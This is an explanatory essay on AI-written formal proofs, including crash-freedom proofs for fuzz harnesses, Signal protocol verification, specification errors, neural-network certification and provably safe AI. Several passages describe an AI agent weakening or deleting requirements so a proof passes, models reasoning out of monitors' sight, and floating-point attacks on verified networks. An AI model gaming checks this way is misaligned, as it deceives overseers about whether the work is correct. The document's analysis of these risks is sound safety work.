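All 123 libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by *fuzzing*. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of odd inputs, runs a program on each, and checks for crashes. Since a library is not a complete program, its developers write a small test program, or *harness*, that passes the fuzzer's bytes to some of the library's functions. A harness for cJSON, a library that reads and writes JSON data, tries to read the bytes as JSON. If they are valid, it uses the library to write the data out again.

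Such a harness already contains most of a specification, because its developers expect it to survive any bytes at all. Anthropic and Theorem turned this expectation into a theorem about the compiled harness:

*For every input shorter than 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.*

The fuzzer checks for crashes only on the inputs it generates. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project covered 239 harnesses, or entry points, and took a few weeks.

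*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length of the proofs as 180 million lines. For cJSON, 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of proof, or roughly 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, about 70 times seL4's ratio. One reason is that the proof covers the machine instructions, including those that start the program and manage its memory, rather than the C code. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Another likely reason is that nobody had to write or read the proofs, so they didn't need to be short. The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis also became far shorter once people wanted a shorter one.

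Working on machine instructions means that the proof does not depend on the compiler and that developers do not have to rewrite existing code in a language designed for verification.

Attempting a proof also finds bugs, because a program that crashes on some input cannot be proved crash-free. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. This is probably the project's most immediately useful result. The bugs are real even if the proof's model of the computer is incomplete, and anyone can confirm them by running the program.

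### What the 239 theorems cover

The theorems apply under narrower conditions than "123 verified libraries" suggests:

- The programs run on RISC-V, a processor design with a simple instruction set. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors.
- Each program has a single thread, meaning that it does one thing at a time, and a fixed amount of memory.
- Each program is *statically linked*, so that all the code it uses is in one file. Most real programs load shared libraries when they start.
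- The proofs assume that Linux responds to the program's requests as a model describes.
- Only code that a harness can reach is covered. A library may have other functions that no harness calls.

Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the theorem applies to the repaired code, so anyone still running the old version has no guarantee. Claude failed to prove some targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those, and the proofs for targets that needed no changes.

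Even under the right conditions, the theorem for cJSON does not show that the library reads JSON correctly. A version that rejected every file without looking at it would also never crash. Claude proved a stronger theorem about the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format. It shows that the code follows the format's published standard.

Still, memory errors are among the flaws attackers most want to find, and "does not crash" is a specification anyone can understand. These libraries' developers also wrote the harnesses long before anyone planned to prove anything about them, so the harnesses could not have been designed to make the proofs easier.

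These programs could eventually provide some of the track record that assessors lack. If all 239 were found to be free of the faults that the theorems rule out, the calculation that required 460 perfect programs for a pnp of 0.01 would support a pnp of about 0.02, with 99 percent confidence. But that calculation treats the programs as independent. All 239 proofs rely on the same model of RISC-V and Linux, so one mistake in the model could invalidate many of them.

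### Signal's encryption, down to the machine code

Three weeks later, Google DeepMind attempted a much richer specification. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) introduced AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that had verified the main cryptographic protections in the messaging app Signal. Google Messages uses the same protocol.

Researchers had analysed protocols like this one for decades, but 日本時事新聞's *グーグル、AIで暗号アプリ「Signal」の実装を数学的に証明 4週間で600万行超* (2026) explains that most of the proofs stopped at the design. A programmer can still implement a sound design badly. DeepMind's agents proved properties of compiled code for 64-bit Arm processors, the kind in most phones. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), they covered four properties:

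- **Confidentiality.** An attacker who controls the network can't read the messages.
- **Authenticity.** An attacker can't pass off a forged message as coming from one of the two users.
- **Forward secrecy.** An attacker who breaks into a phone and steals its current keys still can't decrypt messages sent earlier.
- **Post-compromise security.** After the attacker loses access to the phone, later messages become secret again.

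The last two are possible because Signal keeps changing its keys. A phone computes each new key from the previous one by a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse, then deletes the old key. Stealing the current key doesn't reveal the earlier ones. The phones also regularly mix fresh random values into their keys, which eventually locks out an attacker who has stolen an earlier key.

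These proofs show that an attacker with an ordinary computer has almost no chance of success without breaking one of the underlying cryptographic algorithms. They assume that the algorithms are sound, and the weaknesses announced in December 2026 show that this kind of assumption can fail.

Against an attacker with a future quantum computer, the agents proved only that the handshake, in which two phones agree on their first key, stays secret. Their proof was *symbolic*, meaning it assumes that encrypted data can be read only with the right key. Such a proof can expose mistakes in how a protocol uses encryption, but it can't account for an attacker who finds a mathematical weakness in the encryption itself.

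### Six million lines of proof and 26,000 lines of trust

DeepMind's researchers used several models to translate Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification. Agents running on Google's Gemini models then wrote the proofs in Lean and marked about 1 percent of the codebase for people to examine more closely. The project took four weeks, and DeepMind estimates that a team of experts would have needed years.

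Published figures for the length of the proof differ. The technical paper gives about 6.5 million lines, and the "over six million" in DeepMind's announcement is presumably the same number rounded down. The short summary attached to that announcement gives "over three million", which may count only part of the proof or come from an earlier draft. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result, because Lean's kernel checked the proof.

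The more important number is 26,000, which is how many lines a reader has to trust. These lines contain the security specifications and the description of what each Arm instruction does. At ten seconds a line, a person could read them in nine working days, compared with about nine working years for the whole proof. But a person can read such lines without understanding them, as Benjamin Pierce found with seL4's main theorem.

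The proof also covers less than the Signal app. The agents verified a small command-line program built with libsignal, the library that implements the protocol. They verified only the parts that set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages, and left out key generation. If a phone generated its keys from predictable numbers, an attacker could guess them, and the four properties would give very little protection. Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, criticises headlines that implied Signal had no bugs, because nobody had checked the app itself or ruled out crashes and memory leaks in the library.

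Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, nevertheless called the automatic translation of real code into Lean theorems a major breakthrough. Earlier efforts covered only small pieces of code, and matching the running code to the design took a lot of manual work. Kret's assessment seems right. The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi exploited a gap between two separate proofs, and a single checked argument from the protocol's goals to the machine code leaves fewer places for such a gap.

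### Intel processors, a compiler and seL4

Even starting a program is hard to verify on ordinary PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof about a complete run of a Linux program on x86, the processor family that Intel and AMD make. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 began the project in mid-September 2026, using AI models and expert guidance, and published this first result on 30 October.

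Before such a program reaches its own first line, the standard C library, glibc, runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as the smaller library that Anthropic and Theorem used on RISC-V. On RISC-V, the routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions and 4 branches. The version that glibc uses on Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because it is optimised for speed. The theorem assumes that exact processor model. It allows the program to crash during start-up but limits what the program may do before then.

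Earlier in 2026, Zoe Paraskevopoulou used Claude Code to prove that one stage of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own language, preserves the meaning of programs. The proof was about 7,800 lines long and took about 96 hours. A human expert guided the work but wrote none of the proof. Claude used an existing proof as a template, one that experts had spent months writing for a closely related stage.

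Jianyu Zhang and colleagues tested a small AI model on 660 theorems from the existing proof of the seL4 kernel, and it proved about half. People had already worked out which theorems were needed and how they fit together. That planning is a large part of verifying a kernel, so the result doesn't mean the model could have done half of the original project.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

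A checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, write that a checker can't confirm whether the model matches the program or whether the specification expresses what people want. When AI writes the model, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the model or the specification, either can be wrong without anyone noticing.

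People also get specifications wrong, even for short programs. CLEVER is a set of 161 programming exercises for testing whether AI can write verified code in Lean. Each exercise has a reference specification, and the benchmark was designed to exclude any that a useless program could satisfy. An audit still found 80 of the 161 specifications arguably wrong. These errors are arguable because an exercise stated in English often has more than one reasonable reading. If careful authors and auditors disagree about half of these small exercises, a specification for a database or a web browser is likely to raise many more such disputes.

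AI-written models of real systems can be syntactically correct without matching the systems' code. SysMoBench tests whether language models can describe existing software in TLA+, a language for modelling designs. Tolmach and Klaus report that the descriptions scored near 100 percent on syntax but only about 46 percent on matching the code. When the SysMoBench team asked Claude to describe etcd, a distributed database, it returned essentially the textbook version of Raft, the published protocol that etcd uses. That description passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code.

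Another description, of a system called ZooKeeper, contained an error in the voting. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, and a server may change its vote. The real code stores one vote per server, so a new vote replaces the old one. The AI-written model put all votes in a set and never removed the old ones. If a server switched from candidate A to candidate B, the model would still hold its vote for A, so a proof about elections in the model would not apply to the real code.

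The third kind of error arises when AI translates an ordinary mathematical statement into a formal one. FaithformBench, which Cornish and colleagues published in 2026, tests what such translators do with false statements. In one case that Tolmach and Klaus describe, a translator called Kimina turned a false claim into a provable one:

1. The claim was "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". This is wrong. Adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9, and 9 × 5 is 45.
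2. Kimina wrote, in Lean, that for every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The original claim did not say that x was a natural number.
3. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, because the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. The x that works is about 1.46.
4. In logic, an "if" statement whose condition can never be true counts as true. Lean therefore accepts a proof of the statement, and would equally accept one with 45 or 7 in place of 51.

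Someone who saw only that the proof had passed would conclude that the arithmetic was right. If Kimina had made x a real number, the formal statement would have been false and so impossible to prove.

Every specially trained translator that Cornish and colleagues tested made silent changes of this kind, and the ones that were best at translating correct statements made them most often. So better scores on ordinary translation tests don't show that the problem is going away. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5 percent of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics passed Lean's checks, but only 60.5 percent meant the same as the original. Asking a second AI system to judge the result helps only partly. In a study of program specifications, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures.

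These findings are some evidence against Kleppmann's view that losing subtleties in translation was a manageable risk. He may still be right for projects like DeepMind's, where experts reviewed every specification. The risk is greatest when an AI agent writes its own specification and gets rewarded for finishing the proof, since weakening the statement is often easier than fixing the program.

### Ways to catch a bad model or specification

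Some of these errors are easy to check for. Rushby advises showing that at least one example satisfies all of a specification's assumptions. This check would have exposed the impossible condition 3ˣ = 5 immediately. An AI system can run it as well as a person can, and the proof assistant can confirm the example.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend producing models of programs by *mechanical translation*. Developers write a translator with a fixed rule for each construct in the programming language, instead of asking a language model to read the code and describe it. If a rule is wrong, correcting it fixes the model of every program that uses that construct, whereas correcting an AI-written description fixes only that description. Developers can also prove the rules correct, as Leroy's team did for the translation steps in CompCert.

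Proofs about compiled code apply the same idea. The binary is already a precise object, and one model of the processor works for every program. Keles agrees that this removes some of what people have to trust, but he thinks it solves only a small part of the problem. Somebody still has to validate the models of the processor and of Linux, and decide which properties are worth proving.

An easier check is to run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. That proof would be of little use if the description were wrong. OpenNET reports a test of more than 1.7 million random Python programs, in which the interpreter agreed with the standard Python interpreter 99.95 percent of the time. The remaining 0.05 percent, around 850 programs,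 involved known edge cases. As with any testing, the results don't show how the interpreter behaves on programs outside the test.

Developers can also plant bugs to see whether a specification is strong enough to exclude them. DeepMind's team put two historical bugs back into test versions of the Signal program, and for each one AlphaProof Code produced a checked proof that the faulty version violated a security theorem. This is good evidence that the specification is not empty, but two bugs are a small sample, and both were of known kinds. AI could also make it routine to disable random pieces of code, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet, because it can attempt a new proof for each damaged version.

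An unreviewed formal model can still be useful for finding bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code, asked Claude to formalise part of Anthropic's software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this excellent bug-finding, though it doesn't establish that the code is now correct. Keles points out that anyone can check a bug report by reproducing the failure, but a claim that no input can cause a failure depends on every definition behind it.

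### What happens when the code changes?

Re-verifying seL4 after a change took its team anywhere from less than a week to a person-year. AI reduces this work, but proofs about compiled code are more sensitive to change than proofs about source code. Updating the compiler or changing its settings can alter the machine instructions even if the source stays the same, and the old proof then no longer applies to the new compiled file. On x86, even the same file may behave differently on another processor, because glibc chooses its routines to suit the processor.

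The theorem about a fuzz test is easy to carry over. "Exits normally on every input below 64 MB" means the same thing for the next version of cJSON as for this one, so nobody has to review a new specification. An AI system could discard all 630,000 lines of the old proof and write a new one. A human team would never do that, which is why the seL4 team cared so much about which invariants a change would break. It is still unclear how easily AI can repeat the work for each release. The Anthropic and DeepMind results are about fixed versions, and each took weeks, so a project with monthly releases could spend most of each month waiting for its proof.

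A protocol's specification has to change when the protocol does. If Signal added a feature to its handshake, experts would need to review the affected part of the 26,000 trusted lines and its effect on the rest. An AI agent that maintains the proof should not be able to edit those lines on its own. Otherwise, when a new version fails a requirement, the agent could make the check pass again by deleting the requirement. Keeping the requirements in a separate file guards against this. The volunteers who checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did the same with its statement.

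### Who reviews the specifications?

When only a few hundred people could write such proofs, readers could rely on those people's reputations, and nobody would spend years proving a trivial property of a kernel. Other researchers also found mistakes in the best-known results by reviewing them and building on them. Keles argues that AI has removed these safeguards. He guesses that it has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, while the number of people able to judge a specification has not grown nearly as fast.

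What changes when AI writes the proofs depends partly on the kind of software. For a database, engineers can often agree on precise properties, such as never losing a saved record. Keles compares a user interface to a car seat, which designers base on guidelines and customer preferences but have no formula for getting right. A team can prove that a button never crashes the program, but users have to judge whether it is in a sensible place.

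Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have proved and the assumptions behind the proof. He credits both Anthropic and DeepMind with stating their limitations, and a buyer could reasonably demand that any vendor do so. "Verified cJSON" would become a claim that one test program never crashes on inputs below 64 MB, on a modelled RISC-V computer. A company that runs cJSON on x86 servers could then see that the proof does not cover its machines.

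## Can a neural network be verified?

A proof about cJSON has a clear goal, because everyone can agree that cJSON should not crash. We can rarely state a goal so precisely for a neural network. A *neural network* is a program that turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photo, into another list, such as a score for each thing the photo might show. It does this through layers of *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the total.

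The code that does this is short and mostly multiplication and addition. The methods that worked for Signal's code could prove that it gets the arithmetic right. But the same code can run a network that reads traffic signs or one that looks for tumours, depending on the weights, which number from thousands to trillions. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network does well on a large set of examples. No programmer chose them, so nobody can explain what each one is for the way the seL4 team could for each line of C.

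Nobody has a specification for the network's behaviour either. To prove that a network recognises cats, somebody would first have to define, in terms of pixel brightness, which photos show a cat. With such a definition, there would be little need for the network. Researchers have therefore looked for narrower properties that they can state exactly.

### A network with two neurons

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Here is a very small network of this kind:

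h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.

*Interval arithmetic* works out the range of each quantity in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same goes for h₂, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This proves y ≤ 2, which is true but too weak. The method doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same inputs. They can't both be 1, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ have opposite signs.

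Splitting the problem into two cases gives the right answer:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.
- If x₂ ≥ x₁, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = x₂ − x₁, so y = x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1.

A ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. Once each ReLU's state is fixed, the whole network becomes a linear formula, which computers handle easily. But *n* ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

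The number of cases is always finite, so undecidability is not the obstacle here, but *Reluplex* (2017) proves that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a method that was fast on every network would also be fast on a huge class of puzzles for which nobody knows a fast method. In one of these puzzles, called 3-SAT, the solver gets a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c" and has to find true and false values that satisfy them all. A single ReLU can check a condition. With 1 for true and 0 for false,

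1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. Other neurons can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A network can then add up the results for all the conditions, and a proof that the total never reaches its maximum is a proof that the puzzle has no solution.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks, and the ones people actually train may be easier.

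### From days to seconds

The developers of the Reluplex solver tested it on networks for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advice. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write concrete requirements. For example, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must never advise that there is no conflict.

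Reluplex builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver lets the input and output of a ReLU be temporarily inconsistent and corrects them as it goes. It splits a neuron into two cases only when necessary, and often it never needs to. This let it analyse networks ten times as large as earlier methods could, although some checks took days and some never finished.

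Newer tools mostly combine *bound propagation* with *branch and bound*. In bound propagation, the tool replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. If z is between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2, since this line meets the ReLU at both ends and lies above it in between. For the two-neuron network, this gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

Because these bounds are formulas in the inputs, the inputs cancel, which proves the property without any splitting. Interval arithmetic failed because it kept only a range for each neuron.

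The lines are not exact. When x₁ = x₂, both neurons output 0, but the upper line allows each a value as high as ½. In a deep network this slack builds up from layer to layer until the final bound is too loose to prove anything. The tool then branches, which means it splits one neuron, or the range of one input, into two halves and computes tighter bounds for each. It splits a half again only if its bound is still too loose. The number of pieces can still grow exponentially, but graphics processors can work on many of them at once.

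### How large a network can the tools handle?

Researchers compare their tools every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), covers 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. To solve a problem, a tool must prove the property or find an input that violates it, within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94 percent. It also won the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

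Many of the problems require a *robustness certificate*, a proof that the network's output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. The table shows some of the 2026 results.

| Networks | Weights in each | Property | Problems solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice meets engineers' requirements | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predicted settings respect physical limits, within a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
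| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Robustness to small pixel changes | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | Robustness to small pixel changes | 178 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Robustness to changes in one pixel, several or all | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Robustness to small pixel changes | 123 of 200 |

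Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a violation in the other 47.

A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. The tools did better on VGG-16, a network with 138 million weights, than on transformers a thousand times smaller, partly because some of the VGG-16 problems change only one pixel. Success rates also depend on how people picked the problems. For CIFAR-100, they left out any that a basic method could solve.

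The figure for transformers is the runner-up's score, because the top score is hard to believe. A tool called ACT officially scored a perfect 200, but hardly any problems in the set have a known violation, so a tool that wrongly approved everything would get the same score. ACT also solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems and received ten penalties for incorrect results elsewhere.

Eight of the 13 tools received at least one such penalty, either for a wrong answer or for claiming a violation without a valid example. Even α,β-CROWN got one, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden violations. The competition does not require a proof that a small kernel could check, so a user has to trust the whole tool. Ladner and colleagues call checkable proofs a longer-term goal. That goal looks more urgent now that AI also writes verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck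 with Claude Code in two months, and it came second, solving 3,108 problems with no penalties.

### A certificate that holds with 99 percent confidence

*Randomised smoothing* uses only the network's outputs, whereas bound propagation has to track values through every layer. The user runs the network on many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes the most common label. This procedure defines a new classifier, and the certificate applies to that classifier instead of the original network.

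Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing the vote. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. If the winning label has a probability of at least p_A on a noisy copy, and every other label has a probability of at most p_B, then the vote stays the same within a radius of

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

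Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58.

This is because moving an image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. In the worst case, a move of 0.58, or 2.33σ, lowers the winner from 2.33 standard deviations to 0, a probability of 50 percent, and raises the runner-up from −2.33 to 0, so the two tie. After any shorter move, the winner is still ahead.

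The exact value of p_A is unknown, so the user must estimate it by sampling. About 460 noisy copies that all get the same label give 99 percent confidence that p_A is at least 0.99, by the same calculation as for a run of perfect programs. The certificate carries a 1 percent risk of being wrong, which more samples can reduce. A larger radius requires far more samples. With 46,000 unanimous copies, the user could claim p_A ≥ 0.9999, but the radius would grow only from 0.58 to 0.93.

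The method works on large networks because it does not depend on their internal structure. Cohen and colleagues built a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photos in 1,000 categories, that was both correct and certified on 49 percent of test images at a radius of 0.5. The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to an image's colour values. The certificate therefore covers a change of half the range to one colour value in one pixel, or a change of about a third of one brightness step to all 150,528 values in a typical image.

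Other researchers have adapted smoothing to regions that are not round, and some have found limits to what it can achieve, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022).

### What a robustness certificate leaves out

A certificate shows only that the label stays the same, so a wrong label can be certified too. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses certificates to measure an attack's strength. Its method takes an altered image that fools the smoothed classifier and computes a region around it in which the classifier provably keeps giving the wrong label.

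Small distances also don't cover most of the harm people worry about. A photo of a stop sign in fog, or of one covered with stickers, is far from the original photo when measured pixel by pixel. One set of VNN-COMP problems covers a real-life change, the movement of a robot's camera, but the movements it allows are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and an attacker has no reason to stay within such limits.

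Training a network to be certifiable can also make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories. One labels 84 percent of test images correctly and has certificates for 66 percent against an attacker who may change every colour value by up to two steps out of 255. The figures for a similar network fall to 57 and 35 percent when the attacker is allowed eight steps. Ordinary networks label more than 95 percent correctly but have no certificates.

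The ACAS Xu and power-grid problems seem more useful. Their requirements come from flying and from the physics of electricity, so a violation would matter to an engineer. But people can write such requirements for only a few tasks, and they usually use neural networks for the others.

### Rounding can invalidate a certificate

Most of these proofs treat weights and pixels as real numbers with unlimited digits. Computers use *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round off the rest. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 1. A computer that works from left to right in the usual double precision, rounding down, gets 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more binary digit than double precision can store. If the computer does the subtraction first, it gets 1.

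The order of additions therefore matters, and it can vary between systems and even between runs. *TAO* (2025) cites evidence that proofs assuming exact real-number arithmetic can certify networks that fail when a computer rounds the numbers. The midpoint proof had a similar flaw because it assumed integers could be any size.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that an attacker could use floating-point error to exploit verified networks. They efficiently found inputs to a trained network that disproved a verifier's robustness claims. They also designed a network whose weights caused another verifier to give wrong results. A dishonest supplier could presumably design such a network and sell it with its certificate.

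Verifiers can allow for rounding by adding the largest possible error to every bound, as Jia and Rinard recommend. A buyer could also require the correct label to outscore the others by more than that error. But the allowance has to cover every order in which the deployed system might add numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that existing verifiers check the wrong network, the ideal one instead of the deployed one.

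Rounding also made it hard to tell which tool was right at VNN-COMP. Earlier rules accepted examples that only nearly violated a property, so one tool could prove the property, another could report a violation, and the organisers might have to count both as correct. Since 2026 they have run every example on the same fixed version of the software. They acknowledge that borderline results still depend on numerical details.

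### What has anyone proved about language models?

Language models are *transformers*, networks in which each word's representation can draw on those of other words. This involves multiplying computed numbers together, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. The vision transformers in the table had two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification feasible. A language model with a trillion weights is about 13 million times as large.

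VNN-COMP includes a test on text. A language model converts a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies the list, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The test's designers produced typos and paraphrases of each sentence and found the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. Each tool must determine whether the small network gives the right label everywhere in the box. The two best tools solved all 1,080 problems, and this property held in 418 and failed in 662.

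Both numbers are hard to interpret. A violation may be harmless, because many points in the box don't correspond to any sentence. A proof covers only the box, and a paraphrase that nobody thought of may fall outside it. The proof also leaves out the language model, which does most of the interpretation of the sentence.

As of October 2026, work on verifying language models still consisted mainly of probing and testing, according to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026). That paper relates transformers to a simpler kind of mathematical machine and offers a statistical test of whether two models' output distributions match within a tolerance. There seems to be no proof yet that a widely used language model meets a safety requirement for every prompt.

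A provider can prove which model produced a response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a particular model and attaches a cryptographic proof to each answer. A customer can then check that nobody has substituted a cheaper model or tampered with the text. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. The proof shows only that the promised model produced the answer, which can still be false or dangerous.

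### Could interpretability supply the specification?

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. If they succeeded, they could describe the network's behaviour in terms people understand and then prove properties of that description.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves minimum accuracy levels for one-layer transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. One way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every input, which takes about 17 million runs for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. This is impossible for a model that reads 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, because the number of inputs has about 4,700 digits. The researchers found shorter proofs by using their understanding of how the small network finds the largest number, which let them avoid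 checking most inputs separately.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation, and returns a worst-case bound on performance. More faithful explanations give tighter bounds. This is sensible, because a poor explanation should loosen the bound without making it false.

The main obstacle was the part of the network that the explanation did not cover. Suppose 1,000 parts each have an unexplained effect of 0.01 on the output. If the effects point in random directions, they mostly cancel and add up to about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for them all pointing the same way and adding up to 10. The researchers suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases, which would not protect against a worst-case input.

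Some researchers think networks are easier to understand than this suggests. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata attributes much of the earlier confusion to quirks of one old image network. In newer designs, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the comparable layer were easy to interpret.

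testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, cites another Goodfire result. Removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in a language model increased its average error by only 2.9 percent. The blogger notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether such results hold for their unpublished designs. For proof there is a further problem, which is that 2.9 percent is an average. The activations that hardly matter on ordinary text might matter a great deal on the one prompt that an attacker chooses.

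The largest teams have meanwhile become less ambitious. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Lewis Smith and colleagues, explained in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to more practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully. This has proven difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason for the hurry is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss a problem.

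Even with a complete account of what a model does, people would still have to decide what it should do. A partial account might at least give them terms for writing requirements. If researchers could reliably identify the internal activity that accompanies deception, for example, they could write the requirement "this activity never occurs while the model is reporting test results". Any proof of that requirement would depend on having identified the right activity. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

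## Could an AI system's effects on the world be proved safe?

Even a proof about everything a language model can output would not cover what happens when people and machines act on that output. A DNA sequence is harmless as text, but a laboratory could use it to make a virus. Some researchers want proofs that include such consequences.

### The argument that only proof is enough

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect to surpass the best humans at hacking, persuasion and planning. They argue that however clever an AGI becomes, it cannot prove a false statement or do something provably impossible. Proofs are also easy to check, and a checker for the proof system Metamath is only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore use designs and plans from an AI they don't trust, as long as each came with a proof and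 the AI had not written the checker.

In what Tegmark and Omohundro call a *provable contract*, secure hardware checks a proof that an action meets a specification before it carries the action out. A drone would not take off, and a chip would not run a program, without such a proof. Neural networks would help discover algorithms, but the deployed software would mostly be ordinary code, which is easier to verify. The contracts would protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, and then the chips that run AI.

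"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that safety requires proof, citing Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem states that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. The paper infers that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

The lack of a safety proof doesn't show that a system has a flaw. If a property can't be proved from the axioms, it fails in some world that fits them, but that may not be our world, because the axioms may leave out the fact that makes the system safe. If the description of a finite computer is complete, every true safety property has a proof, because someone could in principle check every state. But 300 bits of memory already have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, so a proof may exist that nobody will ever find.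 The history of software still gives reason to suspect flaws, since complex systems that nobody has verified usually turn out to have them, and a very capable attacker would find more.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

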